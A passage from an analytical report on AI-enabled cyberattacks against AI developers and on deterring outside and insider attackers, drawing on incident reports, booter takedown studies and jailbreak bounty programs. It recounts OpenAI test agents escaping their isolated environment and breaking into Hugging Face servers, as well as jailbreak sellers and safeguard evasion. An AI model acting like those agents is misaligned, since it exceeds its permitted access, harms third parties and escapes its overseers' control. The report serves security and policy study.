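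These scores measure how worrying an account looks, not whether its owner broke into anything. Guru and colleagues add the components of the score instead of multiplying them, so an account can score well above zero with no known victims. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### How investigators caught them

Anthropic found its cases by monitoring how people used its models. This method works only if the attacker uses a model whose developer monitors its use, and even then the developer may not know who the attacker is. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

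The Chinese-speaking hacker had carelessly left a copy of Cairn, a free program for coordinating AI agents, open to view on the internet. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was scanning for such copies. He found about two dozen in criminal use and could follow the attacks as they happened. One of the other hackers had stolen a large collection of credit card data, and another had tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

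Public cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers. AI might make carelessness more common, since people can now carry out attacks they don't understand well enough to hide. But a careful person who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with a developer.

It can also be hard to tell whether an attacker is working alone. AI-assisted attacks hit at least five South Korean lenders around the start of October 2026. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, but the police did not yet know whether they were looking for an individual or an organised group. Before AI agents, that much work would have suggested a group.

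### The Hugging Face break-in

None of these people is known to have attacked a leading AI developer. The best evidence of what AI agents could do to an AI company comes from an accident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human directed the attack, but a person with similar models could attempt one like it on purpose.

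According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring how well two models could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and was running the models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the test problems appear to have been impossible. The agents got out of the test environment and looked for the answers on Hugging Face.

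Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a first foothold to control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes passwords, code and private test data, but no model weights.

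According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. A human attacker with the same control over those servers might have been far less restrained.

OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same series of tests, but the staff on duty let the tests continue. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. It repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own models until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

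An outsider would have had a harder time against OpenAI than its own agents did. The agents were more like insiders because they started inside its research systems and had working passwords for some of them. For some attempts, they also had far more computing power than OpenAI sells to customers, and the unreleased model did most of the work. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face and got onto a server, but it couldn't get much further.

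The Hugging Face example is more worrying because the agents had no special access. They reached the company's private code using only passwords that some of its users had accidentally published. OpenAI now expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately, and considers such attacks a credible near-term threat to large organisations.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that nobody should have been surprised that the models could do this, although the details would have been hard to predict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites several independent tests. In one, the UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task the institute estimated would take human experts several working days.

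Epoch AI published this the day after OpenAI announced the incident, when it was easy to pick out the tests that had pointed toward it. But those tests existed beforehand, and OpenAI was running one of them at the time. They could not establish whether a model would attack a real company without being told to. That limitation matters less for judging lone attackers, who would give the instruction themselves.

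### Familiar attacks, done faster

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, part of which Verizon worked on with Anthropic. The two companies compared the methods attackers had asked AI to help with against a public catalogue of known methods. TechTarget reports that uncommon methods made up less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions. According to the personal blog jcmunera.pages.dev, the data covered 793 attackers, and the typical method already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware. Fewer than 1 percent of the attackers were rated a high or critical risk.

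Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents* quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main effect is "currently operational". Attackers use AI to do more of what defenders already know how to detect. If that is right, a company that can stop familiar attacks by a skilled team should also be able to stop one person with AI.

The finding is less reassuring for companies that struggle with familiar attacks, because an attacker who can exploit a known software flaw before the company repairs it doesn't have to invent anything new. Verizon also warns that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit such a flaw from months to hours. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already using, and that the median repair time rose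 from 32 days to 43.

The data is also dated, because Verizon published its report in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the campaigns of that autumn. Anthropic's September report still found that no operation depended on an entirely new kind of attack, but the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. A group in China that included two undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. An attacker can use a new flaw of a familiar kind to break into a company that has repaired every publicly listed flaw.

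### Who has the best models

Developers restrict the models that are best at hacking. Anthropic's September report found malicious hacking only with the company's less capable models, not with Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, though the report covers only the hacking Anthropic detected. Guru and colleagues say the company now blocks clearly criminal requests to its most capable models as they arrive and makes security professionals apply for permission to do riskier work.

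OpenAI says the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It also found that its standard instructions for Codex, its programming agent, cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside a test to less than 1 percent of the previous level. Only the filters offer much reassurance about lone attackers, because the instructions discourage a model from straying from its task, and a lone attacker would assign the break-in as the task.

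None of these restrictions applies to an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines. In July 2026 Epoch AI cited estimates that GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was as good at hacking as Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. If the same delay applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, an equally capable open-weight model would be released between about November 2026 and February 2027. Epoch AI warns against simple projections like this because Sol and Mythos were such a large jump that open-weight developers may need longer to catch up.

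Until they do, defenders have the better tools. Epoch AI expects that the most capable models have mostly helped security so far, since companies have disclosed and repaired many more serious flaws. Hugging Face also used AI to respond to the break-in, running a Chinese model on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

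This advantage depends on people installing the repairs. When a software company announces a flaw and its repair, attackers learn about the flaw too. A customer who installs the repair the same day is safer than before, but one who takes 43 days may be worse off, because an AI agent could find and attack the unrepaired system within hours. AI therefore most helps defenders with enough staff to install repairs quickly.

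### Laboratories and their vendors

The attacker who tried hardest to use AI against AI companies got into a vendor but not into Anthropic. This Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had previously stolen data from hotel booking and payment companies. The attacker broke into a system that an AI vendor used to evaluate models and took the vendor's keys to several developers' models. In a second campaign, the criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

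GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether GTG-50020 is one person or several, and it is reporting on its own successful defence. Still, this is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim, and the attacker wanted only to use the model, which should be easier than stealing the weights.

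The result makes sense if a developer has several independent layers of security. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of getting past each of four layers has a 0.01 percent chance of getting past them all. If AI doubles the chance at each layer to 20 percent, the overall chance rises to 0.16 percent, which is 16 times higher but still small. But AI also reduces the effort each attempt takes, so an attacker can make more of them. Over 100 independent attempts, the same doubling raises the chance of at least one success from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, though so many attempts on one company would probably alert its security team.

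AI also doesn't make the weights file smaller, so an agent that kept its transfers below a limit on data leaving the company would have to go unnoticed for weeks.

An outsider working alone with AI agents is still unlikely to steal frontier weights from a well-defended laboratory, although RAND's 2024 scores for lone attackers now look too low. Against ordinary companies, a capable individual with AI can already do the work of RAND's next class of attacker, a crime syndicate with ten professionals, but without its money or contacts. A developer whose security is only good enough to stop lone professionals can no longer assume it will stop them. Anthropic and Google both say they prepare for attackers stronger than lone professionals.

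Vendors are in a worse position. *Verizon DBIR* (DeCarlo, 2026) reports that weaknesses at business partners played a part in nearly half of all breaches. A small company that tests models or supplies training data may have few security staff, and an attacker whose agents can try 30 such companies in four days needs only one to be careless. The attacker would most likely gain access to a model, as in the Mythos Preview case, or obtain keys and customer data. Weights could plausibly be stolen only from the few vendors that hold them, such as companies that run models for others.

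The judgement about vendors is fairly well supported, because it rests on several break-ins from different sources. The judgement about laboratories is much less so, because it relies on one reported failure, on security that outsiders can't inspect, and on the assumption that the best hacking models stay behind their developers' safeguards. That assumption could stop being true within months, as soon as somebody publishes an open-weight model as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

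## What deters outsiders?

Deterrence keeps people from attempting attacks that security would otherwise have to stop, by making them expect to lose more than they gain. It becomes more important as AI tools let more people attempt attacks that used to be beyond their abilities.

### Deterrence as a sum

An attack pays if its benefit to the attacker is greater than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of the penalty. If an attacker stands to gain $5,000 and has a 1 percent chance of getting caught and facing a penalty worth $200,000, counting fines, lost earnings and time in prison, the expected cost is $2,000, so the attack pays. If lawmakers double the penalty, the expected cost rises to $4,000, which is still too low to deter the attacker. If the police instead triple the chance of getting caught, the expected cost rises to $6,000 and the attack no longer pays.

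In theory, tripling the penalty would deter as well as tripling the chance of being caught, but real offenders don't seem to weigh the two equally. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, cites a long history of research suggesting that harsh sentences do little to deter crime. One possible reason is that some offenders couldn't pay even the smaller penalty, so raising it to $600,000 makes no difference to, for example, a teenager with no savings.

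The sum also depends on attackers' beliefs about the odds, which are often wrong. If the person in the example thinks the chance of getting caught is one in a thousand, the penalty counts for only $200 in the decision. If the police tripled the real chance, the decision wouldn't change unless the attacker heard about it. Booter operators interviewed by researchers in 2014 were unconcerned about the police. Many of their customers thought that buying an attack was legal, so for them the expected penalty was zero.

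Prosecution can also add to an attacker's fame. Suppose a trial would bring our attacker attention and job offers worth $50,000. The net penalty is then $150,000, and a 3 percent chance of getting caught means an expected penalty of only $4,500, so the attack is profitable again. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard, who found that revenue on online drug markets appeared to rise after heavily reported sentences. News coverage may have advertised the markets, but this doesn't show that it rewarded the defendants.

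### Arrests and sentences

The best field evidence on deterring hackers comes from booters, services that knock websites or gamers offline for a fee. Police have acted against them many times, and researchers can count the attacks and identify the victims by running decoy computers that booters try to use.

Collier and colleagues (2019) combined five years of these records with the running totals that many booters display on their websites. They modelled the number of attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for seasons, and found five periods when the count fell well below the model's prediction. Each period began around the time of a widely reported event.

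| Date | Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closed its section for booters | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police shut down Webstresser, then the largest booter | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018 | An American court sentenced an author of the attack software Mirai | −40% | 8 weeks |
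| December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |

Two of the five drops in attacks followed court sentences, but Collier and colleagues found no significant drop after several other sentences. The harshness of the punishment doesn't explain the difference. Attacks fell after the 19-year-old in the vDOS case received a suspended sentence. Eight months earlier, they had not fallen significantly after another 19-year-old received two years in custody for running a booter that customers had reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks.

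The Mirai case is just as hard to interpret. A court sentenced three men in September 2018 without a significant effect, and the large drop came in October, after one of them received a second sentence. Collier and colleagues suspect that other events were disrupting the market in October, and conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect.

The study can't isolate the effect of arrests either. In December 2016, police in more than a dozen countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter customers. This was during the 13 weeks when attacks were already low because of the changes at Hack Forums, so the arrests may have prolonged the drop or had no effect.

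Looking for drops in attacks first and explaining them afterwards can also mislead, because in a period with more than a dozen police actions and court hearings, any random dip is likely to be near one of them. Coincidence is less plausible when the drops differ between countries. After the police shut down Webstresser, for example, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia, whose citizens have less reason to fear extradition.

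Attacks on targets in the Netherlands, meanwhile, more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues presume that these were reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. In the simple sum, a threat can only make an attack less attractive, but a police operation can give someone who attacks out of grievance a new reason to attack.

### Shutting services down

In the 2019 results, broad operations seemed to work better than single arrests or seizures. Closing the forum section and seizing 15 addresses at once each reduced attacks for at least ten weeks, while the loss of Webstresser alone affected them for only three. A much larger operation later tested this pattern.

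Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In December 2022 the FBI and its partners seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of all those operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 addresses. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

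In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of the seizures using four separate sets of attack records. The first wave reduced attacks by 20 to 40 percent, but for at most about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four sets.

These results considerably weaken the case for takedowns. The authorities seized more than three times as many addresses as in 2018, but the effect didn't last any longer, and repeating the operation less than five months later had almost no effect. The first operation may not have caused all of the drop that followed it, because in two of the four sets of records, attacks also fell significantly around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

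The same doubt applies to the earlier study. Two of its five drops began on 19 December, one in 2017 and the other in 2018. Collier and colleagues adjusted for the time of year, but their model covered only three Christmases, and all three fell within the drops they were trying to explain.

Of the 48 booters that lost their addresses in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, typically within two days. Most had bought a new address that resembled the old one.

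Few customers followed the booters to their new websites, which attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks nevertheless recovered, probably because customers switched to other booters or other kinds of attack. The two largest booters had survived both waves of takedowns. A takedown can evidently ruin a particular business without reducing demand for attacks.

The operation also changed what people on Hack Forums believed. Five years earlier, they had mostly mocked the British police as incapable. After the takedowns, more of them talked about the risk of arrest, and few still claimed that booters were legal or that the police ignored them. Some operators quit, and one told customers that the business had become too risky. In terms of the sum, people now believed both p and F were higher. Attacks recovered anyway, which suggests that either the change was too small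 or, as Vu and colleagues suspect, forum posters are no longer the main customers.

Some customers may not have noticed the seizures, in which case the seizures could not have deterred them. One customer, probably a reseller, had a program that kept sending attack requests to a seized booter for months, sometimes hundreds in a day.

Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized websites came through a public service that hides the user's IP address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. So the police could probably identify many of the customers if they had the time, but they mostly pursue operators because they believe many customers are minors. The chance of getting caught is therefore low mainly because of police priorities, and more officers or faster procedures could raise it.

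### Warnings

Warnings are much cheaper than arrests. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts shown to people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The agency used the adverts to warn them that these attacks were illegal, and the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, where nobody saw the adverts. On a common scale, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, so the number of attacks stopped growing, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on Britain began to increase again a few months after the adverts ended.

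The researchers think many young people start using booters because everyone around them treats it as harmless and practically legal, and that the adverts contradicted this before newcomers got involved. They doubt that the adverts worked by making people recalculate the odds of arrest.

Police in other countries copied the idea, with much less success. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in 2021 and 2022, two in the Netherlands and one each in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used the same kind of records as the British study, covering about two million attacks, and compared each country with similar ones that had no campaign. They counted a fall in attacks as an effect of the adverts only if it was larger than the fall in the comparison countries.

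Five of the seven campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal but rose by 30 percent during the second Dutch campaign. Neither change is good evidence that the adverts prevented or caused attacks. Even if none of the campaigns had any effect, there would be a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.95^7) that at least one of seven tests would look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, and neither result would pass the stricter threshold that statisticians use to correct for this.

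This is the clearest case of later research weakening an earlier finding. The British result came from one campaign in one country, and seven attempts elsewhere failed to reproduce it consistently. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that it may not have been robust. Another explanation is that other police work contributed to the result, since the British police were also visiting young suspects at home and inviting some of them to workshops. The British adverts also carried only the message that attacks were illegal, while the later campaigns included other messages.

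But the later study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Customers of a Dutch booter may attack targets anywhere, and Dutch targets are also attacked from abroad. In records from one booter, 48 percent of the attacks on the Netherlands came from within the country. If that is typical, adverts that persuaded a fifth of Dutch attackers to stop would reduce attacks on the Netherlands by only about 10 percent. The estimate for the first Dutch campaign was a 6 percent increase with a standard error of about 12, so the study could not have distinguished such a reduction from no effect.

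Police also need to know which message to use. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, tested four adverts during the first Dutch campaign. Google showed them about 71,000 times over 14 weeks, mostly to men where it knew the user's sex. When the adverts appeared at the top of the search results, people clicked on them at these rates:

| Message | Headline | Clicks per 100 views |
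|---|---|---|
| Social | "DDoS ruins it for everyone" | 9.3 |
| Legal threat | "A DDoS attack is illegal" | 7.6 |
| Information | "Do you want to DDoS a game?" | 7.0 |
| Fair play | "Play fair; losers do DDoS" | 5.4 |

Booters sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. Moneva and colleagues recommend social messages because an advert that appealed to friendship attracted more interest than one that made a legal threat. But the difference was small, and about 85 percent of the people who clicked left the police's web page immediately.

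A click is also a poor measure of deterrence. People may read that an attack is illegal and close the browser without clicking, and those who do click may only be curious about what the police have to say. The test took place during a campaign that, according to the later evaluation, had no significant effect on attacks, so even the most popular of the four adverts may not have deterred attackers.

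Moneva and colleagues review experiments in which decoy computers warned some intruders, after they had broken in, about monitoring or legal penalties. The warnings did not make a first intrusion less likely and hardly affected repeat visits. Some experiments found that intruders left sooner, but a later one did not. It is also uncertain how many of the intruders were automated programs, which warnings cannot deter.

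Some warnings did work in a different setting, halving the number of people who visited a fake pornography website that researchers had advertised and made to appear barely legal. Those people were one click from the site and may already have felt uneasy about visiting it. Warnings seem more promising for hesitant newcomers than for people who have already decided to act.

### How much of this applies to AI?

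People who copy a jailbreak from a website most resemble booter customers. They need little skill, are often only curious, and many will stop if the first attempt fails. A warning might influence them, and an AI developer can target one much more precisely than the police can with Google ads. The developer sees the request, knows which account made it, and can respond immediately.

Developers can also make a small penalty nearly certain. For someone with an account worth $200, a 50 percent chance of losing it has an expected cost of $100. A $200,000 fine has the same expected cost if the police catch one offender in 2,000. Closing an account costs the developer little and doesn't require a court ruling.

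Account bans deter only people who value their accounts. The seller known as Trim paid $4 for access to Claude, so losing it would hardly matter. Bans also affect honest researchers, whose work can look like misuse.

The law adds little deterrence, because making a jailbreak usually violates a company's terms of use but no clear criminal law. American courts have become more cautious about treating misuse of permitted access as hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a policeman who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the main federal law on computer crime, because he was entitled to use the database. The case did not involve AI, but a prosecutor would face a similar difficulty with a paying customer who types a jailbreak prompt. What people do with the model's answer can still be a crime, as can using somebody else's login.

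If jailbreaking is mostly legal, an advert that threatens prison would be misleading, and jailbreakers would soon find out. The British campaign could correct a false belief because attacks bought from a booter were illegal. Police and developers would need a different argument against jailbreaking, perhaps about the harm others might do with a published prompt.

Takedowns should work better against services than against prompts. Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, and services that sell unrestricted AI both need a website, servers and a way to take payments. Anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt before a forum removes it. The closure of the booter section at Hack Forums is still a hopeful precedent because it made attacks harder to find, although determined customers could still buy them.

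Sellers are often beyond the reach of the police in their victims' countries, and they can move their business. Operators had registered 88 percent of the web addresses in the first wave of booter seizures in the United States, but only 69 percent in the second. The second wave included only 13 addresses, so the drop is only weak evidence that some operators had learned to avoid American companies. A seller of unrestricted AI could do the same, especially one who runs an open-weight model on rented machines abroad.

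The booter studies provide very little evidence about theft of weights or sabotage. Stealing from an AI developer is plainly illegal, takes much more skill than using a booter and attracts a far more serious investigation, so the threat of arrest should deter a thief more than a gamer. Nobody can measure this effect the way Collier and colleagues measured booter attacks. There are tens of thousands of those attacks a week, so a 30 percent fall is obvious. The normal number of known weight thefts is zero, so the record would look the same whether or not a deterrent worked.

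### What followed the suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, a network that sold unrestricted access to AI services, is the best-known attempt to use the courts against such sellers. Microsoft said it sued partly to deter others, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails*. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on.

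After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, some members of the group began to blame each other. This helped Microsoft, which was still trying to identify them. The infighting may also have done the group more lasting damage than losing the website, because members who saw their partners talk to Microsoft's lawyers have reason to work alone or stop.

The lawsuit also provoked retaliation. Somebody published the names and personal information of Microsoft's lawyers, in some cases with photographs. As in the attacks on the Netherlands after the Webstresser operation, people facing a stronger opponent attacked an easier target instead of hiding.

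Microsoft named four defendants in February 2025 and said it had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida. It withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer cases to American and foreign authorities. No judgment or arrest appears to have become public since. Investigations can take years and may be secret, so this doesn't mean the referrals failed.

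Microsoft's civil suit threatens some defendants much more than others. A British defendant has a reputation to lose and perhaps property that a court could seize, while one in Iran can probably ignore an American judgment. If a defendant has almost no chance of having to pay, the amount Microsoft demands makes little difference.

The suit probably disrupted one network, but there is no good measure of its effect on other sellers. Services such as Trim's and Luciferus appeared in 2026, more than a year after Microsoft filed the case. They might have appeared sooner or in greater numbers without the suit. To find out, researchers would need regular records of the number and prices of such services from before the suit, like the weekly records that exist for booters.

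Another Microsoft operation suggests that determined sellers adapt when their business is disrupted. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a service, unrelated to AI, that made criminals' software look as though it came from a verified source. As Microsoft put pressure on the service, the sellers changed how they ran it and then tried to move their customers to another provider. Microsoft also removed fraudulent accounts and strengthened its checks on who could open one.

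Unlike lawsuits, better checks affect the attacker every time. In the opening example, a measure certain to take another $1,000 of the attacker's time or money has as much effect as adding $100,000 to a penalty with a 1 percent chance of being imposed. This helps AI companies, which control who can open an account but not what a foreign court does.

### Legal outlets

A legal alternative can also make an attack less attractive. In the opening example, the attacker gains $5,000 and expects to lose $2,000, so the attack is worth $3,000. If the attacker can't do both, a legal project worth $3,500 would be a better choice, even though the penalty and the chance of getting caught haven't changed.

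Bug bounties are rewards for people who report a flaw privately, and AI companies now offer them for jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past experimental filters on a version of Claude. In the week the challenge ran, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

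That is about $15 for every hour the participants spent, and nearly all of them earned nothing. Most must have come for the challenge or the chance of recognition. This fits survey findings on hackers' motives and suggests that a well-designed puzzle can attract people even if the expected pay is poor.

The challenge was a useful test of Anthropic's filters, but the number of flaws participants found doesn't measure how many attacks the challenge prevented. Some participants would never have tried to jailbreak a model without the invitation. Others may have learned techniques they later used elsewhere. To measure deterrence, a company could open a bounty for some of its models and not others, then compare how many working jailbreaks appear in public for each group.

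A bounty is a weak incentive for someone who already runs a profitable business. A seller with 200 customers who each pay $50 a month takes in $10,000 a month, so a single reward of $25,000 is worth less than three months' sales. Bounties are better suited to people who would otherwise publish a jailbreak for free.

The conditions of a bounty program can deter people who want recognition or believe in openness. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the safeguards against biological misuse in its ChatGPT agent, but participants had to apply for a place and sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy makes sense when a flaw is dangerous, but it denies an audience to people who want recognition. Those who believe in openness may object on principle, as Pliny did when Anthropic would not publish the data from its challenge. A company could give both groups some of what they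 want by letting them publish their findings once it has fixed the flaw.

Researchers who work outside a bounty program also need protection, because testing a safeguard looks the same as attacking it until the person decides what to do with the result. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

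In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that AI developers promise a "safe harbor" to people who test their models in good faith. A company would agree not to sue testers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and independent reviewers could help protect testers' accounts from suspension. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

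Promising not to punish people who report jailbreaks privately makes threats of punishment more precise. If a developer bans everyone who finds a jailbreak, reporting one carries the same penalty as posting it, and posting it also brings an audience. The danger is that attackers will claim to be researchers after the developer catches them, so the promise has to depend on conduct the developer can check, such as whether the person reported the flaw promptly and kept it private.

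The Netherlands has a scheme called Hack_Right for young people who have already committed a crime. It combines a sanction with guidance on what the law allows and a chance to use technical skills legally, for instance with a security company. The later Dutch adverts are based on a similar idea, but Hack_Right reaches people the police have already identified and offers them much more than a web page.

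Moneva and Leukfeldt mention Hack_Right among the police's efforts to change offenders' behaviour, but they give no measured effect on reoffending. The effect of a small scheme would be difficult to measure. Suppose 20 percent of young hackers normally reoffend and Hack_Right halves the rate. Researchers would need to follow about 200 participants and 200 similar offenders outside the scheme to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Prosecutors also choose who takes part, and if they choose the most promising candidates, the scheme will look successful even if it has no effect.

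The scheme suits offenders who act out of curiosity, the easiest group to redirect. But the Dutch register study found slightly more cybercrime during periods when people worked in information technology, so a placement that gives a young hacker skills without supervision could increase offending. For attacks on AI, the obvious equivalent would be a supervised job testing models. It would reach very few jailbreakers, because most commit no offence that would bring them to a prosecutor's attention.

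### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

In July 2026, soon after a government order took Fable 5 offline, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak and said it would stay private for fear of "more model bans". This was a striking change for someone who had built a reputation on publishing jailbreaks within hours of a model's release.

The penalty Pliny feared would have fallen on everyone who used the model, and the stated reason didn't mention arrest or a lawsuit, so this was not deterrence in the usual sense. The benefit of publishing had changed. A published jailbreak was supposed to give people more freedom to use AI, but after the Fable 5 order it might have left them with no model to use. If the stated reason was sincere, it shows that even a committed publisher can hold back when publishing is likely to defeat its purpose.

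One announcement can't establish how common such restraint is, or whether the order caused it. Pliny might have withheld the jailbreak anyway because it was unusually dangerous, or because keeping it private made it more valuable. Announcing a universal jailbreak also brings some of the status of publishing it, without letting anyone check that it works. Someone who wants a company to fail would see a ban as a reason to publish.

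Withholding a jailbreak also leaves the flaw in place. The developer can't repair it unless the finder reports it, and somebody else may discover it. If ten people independently found a jailbreak and each had a 90 percent chance of keeping it private, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35 percent (0.9^10).

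## What deters insiders, and at what cost?

An employer can stop an insider attack by removing the opportunity or by changing the employee's mind. A threat of punishment works only on people who think about the consequences, and most of the saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' study had not. Locks and permissions work without that forethought, but they can't stop engineers from sharing what they remember, so an employer also depends on its engineers' willingness to keep its secrets.

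### Removing the opportunity

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access, which reduces the risk of theft almost in proportion. Delaney and colleagues add that developers should count the people who can access the weights of retired but highly capable models, which are easy to forget once nobody uses them.

Narrower access would have stopped Jack Teixeira, the airman who leaked intelligence on Discord, because his job maintaining computer networks didn't require him to read it. It would also have stopped the Beijing engineer who deleted another department's models. It would have done less against Linwei Ding, whose job at Google gave him legitimate access to confidential information about its data centres. Narrower access also slows research, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that excessive restrictions can make a company dependent on a handful of people and less attractive to talented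 staff.

Two-person approval blocks a sensitive operation on a computer system until a second authorised person agrees. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required this for access to its model weights. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the US National Security Agency announced a similar rule for its system administrators and a plan to cut the number of administrators by about 90 percent. Harold Martin, a contractor who hoarded classified files at home, still went undiscovered until 2016.

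If one employee in 10,000 is willing to steal, the chance that two people picked at random are both willing is one in 100 million. But a thief can also succeed if the second person is honest but careless. If approvers look closely at 40 percent of requests and approve the rest without checking, the thief succeeds 60 percent of the time. Someone who has to approve 50 routine requests a day will probably stop reading them, so a company should require a second person's approval only for rare operations, such as copying weights to a new place or deleting backups.

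Two-person approval would have prevented the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions if the software had enforced it, unlike the review that xAI says an employee got around. The rule would not have helped ByteDance much, because a research team can't get a second person's approval every time somebody changes a training job. It also works only if the two people are independent. The Akhter brothers, for example, could have approved each other's deletions if their employer had left both accounts open.

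Logging records who opened, copied or changed a file, but it prevents nothing unless someone reads the logs. The ByteDance team says login records pointed to a suspect, but it only looked for one after months of damage. Ding copied files for almost a year, so even a monthly review of what staff uploaded to private accounts could have stopped the theft sooner. Administrators are harder to monitor because they may be able to edit the logs, so a company has to keep a copy that the people it monitors can't change.

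Closing accounts promptly would have stopped Muneeb Akhter, who started deleting databases within minutes of his dismissal. It would also have stopped roughly one in four saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' study, who used access that a former employer had forgotten to remove. To be safe, a company has to close every account before it tells the person they are dismissed, and change any shared passwords. These steps don't stop people who act before they resign, as Ding did and as xAI alleges Xuechen Li did.

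It is also an unpleasant way to treat people. Employees whose accounts are closed before anyone speaks to them learn that the company considers them dangerous, when nearly all of them are not. Losing a job was the most common trigger for sabotage in the American cases, so a company that cuts off access abruptly has good reason to be generous with severance pay and references.

These measures protect files much better than conversations. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Officials say the aim was to record sensitive discussions of the company's technology. The charge is unproven, but limiting access to the weights would not prevent such an act.

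Developers don't claim to have solved the problem for files either. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says that stopping "sophisticated insiders" would take more investment than it has made so far. Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. A lone employee has no such help and should be easier to stop.

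### What changes an employee's mind

Most research on workplace deterrence concerns ordinary misuse of office computers. *Effective IS Security* (Straub, 1990) surveyed 1,211 randomly selected organisations about their security measures and the computer abuse they had experienced. Those that invested in deterrent procedures and in security software reported significantly less abuse.

The survey counted only incidents that somebody had discovered. This makes the result more convincing in one respect, because organisations that look harder should find more abuse, yet these reported less. But the survey can't show that the deterrents reduced abuse, because a well-run organisation may both invest in security and give its staff fewer reasons to misbehave.

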